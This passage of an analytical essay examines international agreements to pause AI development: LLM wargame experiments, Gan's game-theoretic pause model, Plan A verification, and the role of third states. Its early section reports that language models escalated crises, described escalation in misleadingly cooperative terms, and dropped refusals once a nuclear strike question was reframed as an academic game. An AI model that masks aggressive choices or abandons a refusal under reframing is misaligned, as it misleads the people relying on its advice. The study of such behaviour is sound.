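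In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so in the second round the models did about as well as chance. Agreement was highest for the wildfire and lowest for the Arctic, which suggests the models may be poor at simulating rivalry between states.

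Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. But the models still explained their choices in mostly cooperative terms, writing a lot about stability and coordination and little about defeating an adversary. A researcher who read only the explanations would miss some of the escalation.

Students aren't heads of government either, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Payne cites an earlier experiment, set in a US-China crisis, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

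### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected their games to escalate because those in earlier studies, such as Payne's, had. They set up a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and let the models choose their own goals. The states avoided war, and did so again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

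League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals that designers set. Their games also let models describe any move, whereas Payne's used a menu, and they ran each version only a few times. They say they can't tell which difference mattered. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer another explanation, that models learn from writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and coercion.

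There is good evidence that game designers can cause escalation without meaning to. The prompt in *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for pairs of models, opened with nuclear and military victory and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. The paper acknowledges that this plausibly skewed the results. A win was worth three points, a draw one, and defeat or mutual destruction nothing, so a model with more than a one-in-three chance of winning could expect more points from fighting than from a draw.

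The program that referees the game also affects how it ends. Payne's games ended in all-out nuclear war three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, the accident rule made an already extreme action more severe.

Wording can determine whether a model takes part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part.

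Running more games doesn't remove these problems. A thousand games with one model and one prompt give a precise estimate of what that model does with that prompt, including its biases. For claims about language models in general, Chupilkin's 320 games are closer to four observations, one for each model. His main comparisons hold within each model, except that messages made no difference to Sonnet because it was already peaceful. But he tried only one wording of each condition.

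Models may also repeat history when they should be reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. An AI race has no history to repeat, but people have written a great deal about how China might respond to American superintelligence, and a model playing China could repeat those predictions instead of reasoning about its situation.

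### Whether such games should guide policy

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study how people think. League and Dawson agree that these games reveal more about models than about how people would fight, but think machine decisions are worth studying too. Leaders may increasingly ask AI systems for advice. If a lagging government asked one whether to sabotage its rival, it would matter a lot whether the answer depended on how an official phrased the goal.

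*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulations should not inform consequential decisions without clear limits on how people build, validate and deploy them. The paper is about simulating societies, not crises, but its call for validation applies at least as strongly here, because there is no record of states attacking each other over AI to validate against. It also opposes simulating a population without that population's participation. A simulated Chinese leadership that Western researchers designed alone would break this rule.

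A government could still use the simulations to decide which questions to put to human players. League and Dawson propose holding one model and one scenario fixed while varying whether the designer sets the goals and whether moves come from a menu, which would take a few hundred runs. Adding a third variable, a lag of six or 18 months, would make eight combinations, or 400 games at 50 runs each. If changing the lag affected the rate of attack less than changing either of the other variables did, the game would be a poor guide to when a lagging state attacks.

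## When an agreement between two rivals holds

In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, two states get 1.0 each if both race and 2.5 each if both pause. An agreement can achieve the better outcome only if it is stable, meaning each state prefers to join it and then to keep it, given what it can detect and how it can respond. The main danger is a breakout, in which one state secretly resumes AI development while the other stays paused.

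Gan adds inspections to this game and calculates how long a pause could last. In the baseline, it could last 18.9 months. The payoffs are invented, so this figure isn't a forecast. The factors that change it are more useful, because most of them would apply to any pause.

### The price of a pause

If one state advances and the other never responds, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 80 percent. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and full control is worth another 4 to the state that advances. That state's expected payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, where the subtracted 0.8 is the cost of developing AI. The waiting state's expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6, where 0.2 is the cost of pausing.

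The agreement works as follows.

1. The leading state proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme if there were one.
2. The lagging state accepts, or it refuses and both states race.
3. Each state pays 27m for the inspections, then decides in private whether to pause or advance.
4. If one state cheats, inspectors may discover it. A discovery helps only if it comes within the response window, the time the other state has to detect a breakout and answer it before it becomes decisive.
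5. After a timely discovery, the state that had paused restarts, and both end up racing.

The threat to restart is credible because racing (1.0) beats waiting (0.6).

Suppose a state cheats, and the chance that inspectors find out in time is p. The cheat gets 1.0 with probability p and 3.2 otherwise, which averages 3.2 − 2.2p. Complying is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore pays unless p is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 percent. Gan assumes that discoveries come at random at a steady rate, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, the monitoring must satisfy

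m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

The states will pay only so much for this. Joining is worth 2.5 − 27m, and racing is worth 1.0, so neither state joins unless

m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if 0.383 ÷ w is at most 0.0556, so the response window, w, must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

With a 12-month window, the states need a monitoring level of only 0.032. At that level, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and each state would give up 0.86 and be left with 1.64.

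This monitoring makes cheating a bad bet, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both states spent the most they were willing to on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would require each state to spend about 5.2, twice what the pause is worth. None of this would reassure a government that regards a rival's breakout as fatal.

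### Why the time to respond shrinks

For a breakout by the lagging state, the response window is its catch-up time, minus however long the leading state takes to restart. Gan's formula for catch-up time, if the lagging state's own research runs at a constant speed, is

catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

G is the capability gap, a is the amount of it that the lagging state's own research closes each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. In the earlier worked example, G was 60 points, a was 2 points and δ was about 13 percent, so the formula gives 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months.

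During a pause that both sides keep, G stays the same because neither state is advancing, but a grows because chips keep arriving. A state can use these chips for customers or safety research and later move them to a secret programme. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so the lagging state's potential research speed doubles every year. If it breaks out after one year, a is 4 and the formula gives 8.2 months. If it breaks out after two years, a is 8 and the formula gives 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research keeps speeding up during the chase and better AI makes it more productive, gives slightly longer times.

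| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the states could still deter cheating, but they would do better to race because the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

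A government watching only its rival's models would miss this, since the gap between the two states' models is as wide at month 24 as on the first day. Fixing the inspection standard when the treaty begins would also be a mistake. A regime that reliably found secret programmes within ten months would be good enough at the start, but by month 12 the lagging state could catch up in under nine months.

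### What moves the date

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leading state needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leading state needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
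| AI takes 36 months to go from automating coding to surpassing every human expert, rather than 18 | 19.1 |

Whether an agreement holds depends most on the cost of inspections and the growth of computing power. The speed of AI progress barely matters, although it dominates most arguments about the race. Delay in responding to cheating is also damaging, and a government could easily take two months to confirm a report, argue about it and order its laboratories back to work.

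The safety term would require the lagging state to match the leading state's safety research as long as both comply. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of a pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting and the states can spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the states still come out ahead if the increase is less than 27 percent.

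### Near equals have less time

Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so a state that keeps up mainly by copying takes much longer to catch up fully than one that keeps up through its own work. In the table, the lagging state is always six months behind.

| Its own research speed, compared with the leading state's | Share of its progress that comes from diffusion | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause holds |
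|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 | It never starts |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | It never starts |

China may be closer to the 27 percent row than to the baseline. The United States has 16 times as much computing power, which by Gan's square-root rule would put China's own research at about a quarter of the American speed. China's lag is a little longer than six months, which would give the United States more time. Still, a sensible first guess is that a pause would last months rather than years.

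If the two states are level, a secret programme puts the cheating state ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring helps. A pause can then work only if a small lead is harmless. If the cheating state needs a six-month lead to do anything decisive, the pause never starts. If it needs nine months, the pause holds until month 5.7, and if it needs 12, until month 12.4.

Nearly equal states are the hardest to hold to an agreement. Parity may make both sides willing to negotiate, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but it leaves them less time to detect cheating once they have signed. Cheaper monitoring therefore matters most for such pairs. Halving the baseline monitoring cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, and a lagging state with as much computing power as its rival could then join a pause that would otherwise be impossible.

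The leading state can gain time by keeping its rival weak. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example by making American models harder to copy, adds about three months to the time the lagging state needs to catch up. Cutting that state's own research speed by a quarter adds one and a half months.

But a weaker rival may also have less reason to comply. The baseline assumes the two states would share control equally in both a race and a pause. If the leading state would get 60 percent of control in both, the pause holds only until month 2.9, because the lagging state gains less from preserving the existing balance and more from overturning it. At 55 percent, it holds until month 10.8. Gan's model doesn't link the two effects, so it can't show whether export controls would help or hurt a deal overall.

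A concession by the leading state could solve part of the problem. Suppose that state expects 60 percent of control in a race but agrees to an even split during the pause. Under Gan's formulas, the pause then lasts until about month 17. The leading state gives up some of its advantage so that its rival has something to lose by cheating.

### What the model leaves out

The cost of monitoring is as invented as the payoffs, and several other assumptions matter as much.

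If the lagging state cheats from the first day and the leading state waits out a full 36-month pause, the lagging state overtakes it. Once ahead, though, the lagging state has nothing left to copy. The leading state restarts with far more computing power and still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. Cheating benefits the lagging state only if it can use its temporary lead to gain a decisive advantage, for example by launching a disabling cyberattack.

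**The leading state might cheat too.** Gan assumes that the lagging state would then have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the pause holds until month 12.4.

**The risk of racing could be too high for the threat to work.** In Gan's game the risk is 40 percent, but it is about 80 percent for a full-speed race in the AI Futures Project scenario from which Gan takes many of the other numbers. At that level, the leading state would rather stay paused than join a race, and its rival can see this, so the threat to restart does not deter the rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. The pause then holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

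Even with enough monitoring, both states may cheat after signing. If each expects the other to cheat, cheating is its best reply, so mutual cheating remains an equilibrium. The agreement therefore needs inspectors and some shared confidence that both sides will comply.

The model also leaves out false alarms and covers a single decision, although real states could renew a pause many times. The prospect of renewal would probably help an agreement hold.

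### Would Plan A pass?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, but does not predict, Plan A, the most detailed proposal for a long pause. Under the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause when it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Gan offers the clock as a test that any such plan must pass, and Plan A's five-year pause is about three times as long as the baseline pause.

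The model assumes that a cheat could secretly use all of its computing power, which Plan A is designed to prevent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes a "trustless" deal that would work even if each side did its best to cheat. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips. Both countries would send auditors to the factories, trace the chips already sold, and move them into data centres that the other side could inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a cheat that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

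Gan's research rule gives a similar answer. A programme with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would run at about 12 percent of full speed. If its stock of chips never grew, it would need nearly 12 years to match the first 12 months of progress at full speed. It would need about eight years if the hidden chips did only research while an ordinary laboratory also had to serve customers. Both times are longer than the pause. But if six months of progress were decisive, they would fall to about five years and three and a half years, so the margin is smaller than it first appears.

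The cost of verification seems manageable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology would take a year or two to get ready.

An open breakout is harder to handle. One government could order its engineers to ignore the auditors and use every chip in the country. Plan A raises the ceiling for both countries together, which makes them equals, and it lets them build up chips for years. If a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's formula gives about two weeks to respond five years into a pause between equals. Plan A would cap the build-up at one doubling a year, which stretches the two weeks to roughly three months. These figures are only a rough guide, since Gan's pause begins at a much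 earlier stage of AI than Plan A's. In either case the auditors would notice the breakout straight away, but it is unclear what their government could do about it.

The plan's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction," under which each country can destroy the other's chips if it accepts losing its own. This resembles MAIM, except that both sides would agree to it in advance. It would remove the prize quickly enough to matter, but only if a president were willing to give the order.

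Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed and the chips survived, the stored-up computing power would make the race to superintelligence much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Someone who thinks extinction is 99 percent likely without a deal loses little by trying one, but someone who puts it at 10 percent and expects a shortage of computing power to keep progress gradual could lose a lot.

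Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it covers at length how the two sides can monitor and threaten each other's chips but includes no procedures for making decisions. Somebody would have to judge when to raise the ceiling, and the two governments might interpret the same safety evidence differently. The project's own list of ways the plan could fail includes cases in which the monitoring works but officials explain away the warnings.

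### Agreements that check and agreements that enforce

Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a simpler test of stability in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would provide these guarantees, and could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing or prevent the chip from doing certain things.

In their test, keeping the agreement is worth 1. Winning the race is worth W, and both losing it and a catastrophe are worth 0. Let d be the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and let q be the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. An agreement is stable if

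W × (1 − d) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the first cheat's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to 56 percent. When the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/W, or 33 percent with W at 1.5, nobody gains by cheating whatever the odds. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/W, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/W.)

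Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an uncontrolled AI. If losing to a rival is worth 0.3 rather than 0, the 74 percent limit falls to 68 percent. Their test also leaves out time. Gan's model suggests that the first state to cheat would have a better chance of winning as chips accumulated during the pause.

The paper compares two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips only provide proof of how they have been used, and a state that breaks the rules can expect its rival to break them too. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size without safety checks. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the members.

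Aarne and Petrie mostly conclude that enforcement is less stable than verification, even though no state can simply walk away from an enforced agreement. If one state secretly finds a way around the restrictions, its rival's chips stay locked, which gives the cheat a longer head start. Under a verification agreement, the rival can abandon the rules the same day, so the first cheat's odds of winning the race stay close to even.

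Enforcement is safer than verification if breaking the rules for even a few hours could be decisive, which they consider implausible at present. It also protects better against a sudden collapse, because a verification agreement leaves both states with large stocks of unrestricted chips. Plan A relies on audits backed by the threat to destroy chips, which looks like an attempt to get the quick response of enforcement without the explosive ending.

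Under their framework, a lagging state also has reason to hold out for a guarantee of the balance of power, which limits the lead itself. A leading state would prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, under which it keeps advancing but promises not to build weapons that threaten others, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. But nobody can list in advance the weapons that future AI will make possible. By the time a weapon appeared that the promise didn't cover, the lagging state would be too weak to renegotiate.

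### Why states refuse inspectors

All of these designs depend on letting a rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough transparency for each side to see that the other is complying, but enough security that what inspectors learn doesn't help their side win a war. When inspections thorough enough to verify compliance would also reveal too much about a state's military, no level of access meets both requirements.

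"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that states often reject arms agreements because the inspections needed to verify them would also expose their weaknesses. It tests this on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to organise his overthrow. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that the programmes were continuing. Between the wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for a general limit on arms, for fear of exposing its weaknesses. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

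Gan's monitoring cost includes money and effort but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If including those secrets raised the cost by 50%, the critical window would lengthen from 6.89 to 10.3 months and the pause would end before month six. If it doubled the cost, there would be no pause.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look the same and it runs through the whole economy. States accepted inspections of nuclear power plants partly because inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft. To learn what an AI model could do, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner used it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency could work. They would settle for leading states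 and companies agreeing on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI recognisable.

I think this objection is strong against an agreement about models and weaker against one about chips, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is more like a battleship than a piece of software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats limits on training compute as a stand-in for limits on dangerous AI, and notes that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would still need access to data centres, though chips that reported their own location might reduce that need. Aarne and Petrie's processors would let the owner choose what to prove, so an inspector could learn only that a training run was below the limit.

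Counting chips shows whether a state is training a very large model, but a pause on capability also has to cover smaller experiments and better algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Their proposal includes verification because the parties don't trust each other, but they concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

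### If China means to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China would sign an agreement intending to break it, because the state that is behind gains whenever everyone else slows down. They expect that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and to develop AI as fast as it can.

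An agreement can hold even when the rivals distrust each other. Gan's model assumes no good faith, since each state cheats whenever cheating benefits it. Coe and Vaynman likewise find that a rival's aggressive aims don't matter if monitoring is sufficient, because cheating brings an immediate response. Gan's breakout payoff of 3.2 is meant to represent roughly the motives that Dodge and Hochberg attribute to China.

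The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, so inspectors would not have helped. The same could happen to an AI agreement if the leading state discovered a breakout and its leaders preferred not to believe it. A plan for rivals who distrust each other therefore has to make the response to a violation as dependable as the inspections.

Smuggling is the other serious problem. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in Singapore where prosecutors charged three men with misrepresenting where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would end up. Current export controls try to keep chips out of China without its help, so they are a poor measure of what joint audits would find. But the earlier calculation of how long a hidden programme would need depends heavily on the estimate that auditors could track down 98.5 percent of chips. If 10 percent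 escaped, that time would fall from nearly 12 years to about four and a half, which is shorter than Plan A's pause.

The same calculation applies to their own proposal. Denying chips to China might lengthen the American lead, and they cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. In the meantime both states would be racing, which is the outcome worth 1.0.

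### How a pause ends

A pause is harder to join when nobody knows how to end it. Finke looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none specifies the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. Their rules on ending mainly cover what happens when one member wants to leave early.

Finke weighs several ways to decide when to relax limits on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies would spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict, and companies with money at stake would lobby it. Finke recommends a fixed period first, during which a new international body works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Each member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

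The fixed period fits Gan's results well if it is short. In the baseline, a lagging state that cheated from the first day of an 11-month pause would still be behind when the pause ended, even if nobody noticed. The states could then inspect each other thoroughly before renewing. Each renewal would have to be shorter than the last because the chips would keep accumulating. It could last about eight months at the end of the first year and about five at the end of the second.

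Plan A warns against counting on a pause to last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the arms control regime broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If agreements tend to decay, the states should decide what they want from a pause and finish it within a decade or two.

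Finke suggests that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Most treaties require longer notice. In a pause between near equals, the notice would be valuable only if the departing state stayed paused until it ran out, so inspectors would have to keep their access until the last day.

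## What other states change

A pause between the United States and China doesn't stop other states, so a third state that trails both gains ground every month the pause lasts.

### How long a third state would need

Take the points from the first section, and suppose the two powers are level while a third state is 180 points behind and gaining 10 a month. It trails by 18 months. The powers then pause. If the third state earns 2 of its monthly points through its own research and copies the other 8, copying closes about 4.4 percent of the remaining gap each month. Gan's formula then gives

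catch-up time = (1 ÷ 0.044) × ln(1 + 8 ÷ 2) = about 36 months

As in a pause between the two powers, a state would arrive sooner if it copied less or if it kept accumulating chips. The last column of the table uses Gan's rate of chip growth, a doubling every six months.

| Monthly points from own research and from copying | Months to catch up if its chip stock stays fixed | Months to catch up if its chips keep doubling |
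|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 16 |
| 2 and 8 | 36 | 23 |

Denying the third state new chips therefore gives the two powers six to 13 more months in this example. The starting lag of 18 months is an assumption and may be too long. On Epoch AI's index, France's Mistral was 12 points, or about ten months of progress, behind the best American model in spring 2025.

A third state can threaten the pact only if the pause lasts longer than that state takes to catch up. In Gan's baseline, a pause between the two powers fails by itself after 18.9 months, before the state that copies most heavily in the table catches up. But the AI Futures Project's five-year pause is longer than every catch-up time in the table. Outsiders therefore matter most to the long pauses that people worried about superintelligence want.

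The third state must also have the researchers and money to do frontier work once there is little left to copy, and the two powers must fail to respond. They would have far more chips and could probably retake the lead soon after restarting. To change the outcome, the third state would therefore have to either use a short lead decisively or lose control of a system more dangerous than any the pause allowed, and the second condition is easier to meet.

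Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a similar estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the US and China both paused without global enforcement, they think the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years".

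Better algorithms could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year, or ninefold over a two-year pause. A later analysis by MIRI suggests that the computing needed to match a level others have already reached might fall 60-fold a year, or 3,600-fold over two years. That rate probably wouldn't continue during a pause, since much of the progress comes from the laboratories that would be pausing. If even part of it continued, a state with few chips would be a more serious competitor than the table implies.

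A third state can also undermine the pact without trying to overtake anyone. MIRI notes that a member could move its forbidden research to a country without inspectors. Each member would then have reason to suspect that an outsider's progress was really its rival's.

### What the two powers could do about it

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) is the most detailed plan for handling outsiders. It remains MIRI's proposal, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses its fifteen articles for general readers.

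The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs above 10²² operations, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips would reach in about a week, need permission. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s has to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

Every member accepts these limits, but only two run the system. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, appoints the head of the technical body that sets the detailed rules, and either country can veto that body's decisions. The Council can amend the agreement without a vote of the other members. American and Chinese inspectors must each approve any medium-sized training run, wherever it takes place, so a French company would need permission from both Washington and Beijing.

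The Council also decides by consensus whether to order a surprise inspection, so either power could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both powers run their own intelligence-based checks, which most other members couldn't do.

In return, members can buy AI chips with a presumption of approval. Outsiders face a presumption of denial for both chips and the equipment to make them. Even members need both powers' consent to buy that equipment, because a state could join, build factories and then leave. MIRI would add access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help for poorer countries, and import bans on AI services from states that stay out.

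If an outsider builds toward superintelligence anyway, the members first impose trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member can sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it. The other members agree not to treat such an attack as aggression if it is measured, and the Council reviews it afterwards. The review would protect a third state mainly from its smaller neighbours, because a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own vote.

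A state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or render them useless. Other states can still attack it later if it resumes the work.

### Why a third state might join or hold out

A third state has little chance of winning while both powers race, so it loses little from an agreement that stops the race. Once the powers have paused without it, its chances improve and it would give up more by stopping.

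Suppose winning is worth 1 to the third state, losing 0, and membership as a junior partner 0.4. If it has a 2 percent chance of winning against two racing powers, it should join any pact that would stop them. If its chance rises to 50 percent because both have stopped, staying out is worth 0.5, so it stays out. But if the powers have more than a 20 percent chance of shutting its project down, it does better to join. If being shut down also loses it 0.3 through sanctions and wrecked hardware, any chance above 12.5 percent is enough. Unreliable enforcement can therefore bring in a state like this, as long as the state believes the threat.

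The threat is less believable against a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia, which Katzke and Futerman argue also has reason to fear an American superintelligence project. A joint US-Chinese laboratory of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose would not reassure Russia, which would then face a superintelligence controlled by both powers instead of one. A pause would reassure Russia more, because nobody would be building superintelligence. But if Russia kept building during the pause, bombing its data centres would be dangerous for the same reasons as a Chinese attack on American ones. Adding a third player also made war more common in the language-model games described earlier.

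Other states have more ordinary reasons to hesitate to join. Countries that already have powerful models could keep using them, while others could not train equally powerful ones. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds. MIRI expects small countries to worry about the cost of monitoring, which is large relative to their economies, and expects companies to lobby against joining if rivals outside can undercut them. It also worries that researchers will move abroad. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If he is right, losing a few dozen researchers could matter a great deal.

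MIRI hopes for at least the level of adherence that the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. Scher and colleagues accept that this may not be enough. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea built them after withdrawing, whereas the draft is meant to stop any state from building superintelligence even once. Their best reason to expect better results is that advanced chips have a much narrower supply chain than uranium. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the main processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features, and two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the supply of specialised memory.

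### What states behind both leaders can do

Some third states have more influence through this supply chain than through their own AI. Washington and Beijing can't enforce chip controls worldwide unless Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea cooperate. Scher and colleagues allow for adding states with "specific leverage" to the Council, and a government that controls a chokepoint would be foolish to sign before asking for a seat. Taiwan's position is the most awkward, because China claims it. The draft would copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

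Withholding chips or equipment, like withholding minerals, works too slowly to stop a race in its last months, because it doesn't affect the chips the powers already own. China is also trying to replace every link in the supply chain. A country with plentiful energy can also attract data centres, which are then within its reach.

That could make it a useful host for the kind of escrow that Patell and Guest consider, benefiting the two powers as well as itself. Scher and colleagues also mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

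Governments that don't control a chokepoint are loosely called "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition, and reports criticism of the theory of how such states could influence AI.

One choice is to join a superpower's camp. Chatham House describes states that commit fully to one country's AI systems. They get guaranteed access, security and lower costs, but give up specialised industries of their own and alliances with similar states. Forethought argues that the United States needs allies to beat China, so middle powers should bargain with it. It advises them to get access to frontier AI, build factories, robots and power supplies that become more valuable as AI improves, and keep any nuclear deterrent they have. It also advises them to then make sure that American superintelligence,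 once it exists, refuses to crush them.

An ally that does all this must still trust its patron's promise to respect its independence after winning, and Patell and Guest found that a leading state has difficulty making such a promise credible. The help that earns the ally good terms also makes the race worse, because it speeds up one side and alarms the other.

Other states may instead seek independence in AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition, assumes that as AI improves, it becomes an instrument of national power and access to computing depends more on strategy than on markets. In the model, countries without their own AI risk falling behind and have to accept foreign supply chains, so more of them try to build it. Forethought advises against this because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

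Pooling computing power speeds up research less than proportionally. Suppose five countries each have 2 percent of the leading state's computing power. By Gan's square-root rule, each could do research at about 14 percent of the leading state's speed. Together, with five times the chips, they could reach 32 percent, a little over twice the speed. A shared project makes more sense as a way to secure useful AI than as a way to win the race.

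Middle powers could also press both leaders to stop. Under one proposal, they would form a coalition that controls exports of AI hardware, bans outsiders' AI services, and imposes penalties that rise in agreed steps toward full economic isolation. It would take effect once members made up a fifth of the world's economy and a fifth of its population. Rich countries could meet the economic condition, but the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have under a tenth of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several large developing countries.

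Critics point out that Washington or Beijing could offer each member a separate deal to defect. Supporters acknowledge that the plan also depends on early action, since a superpower that believes superintelligence is close may accept any temporary economic loss to get it. The plan's main appeal is that if one superpower joined, the other would face both its rival and much of the world economy, which is far more pressure than the middle powers could apply alone.

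### Can deals between pairs slow a race among many?

Getting every state into one agreement is hard. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses a formal model to answer, for laboratories, whether a series of smaller deals could achieve the same result. No one in the model can force anyone else to do anything.

Kapelko's mechanism aims to close Tan's "suicide region", in which players deploy AGI at an expected loss. It works like this.

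1. A neutral matchmaker finds two laboratories that could usefully share computing power, data or research, and arranges a deal that makes both more valuable.
2. The pair pays a fee.
3. The fee funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. This raises the chance that deployment is safe.
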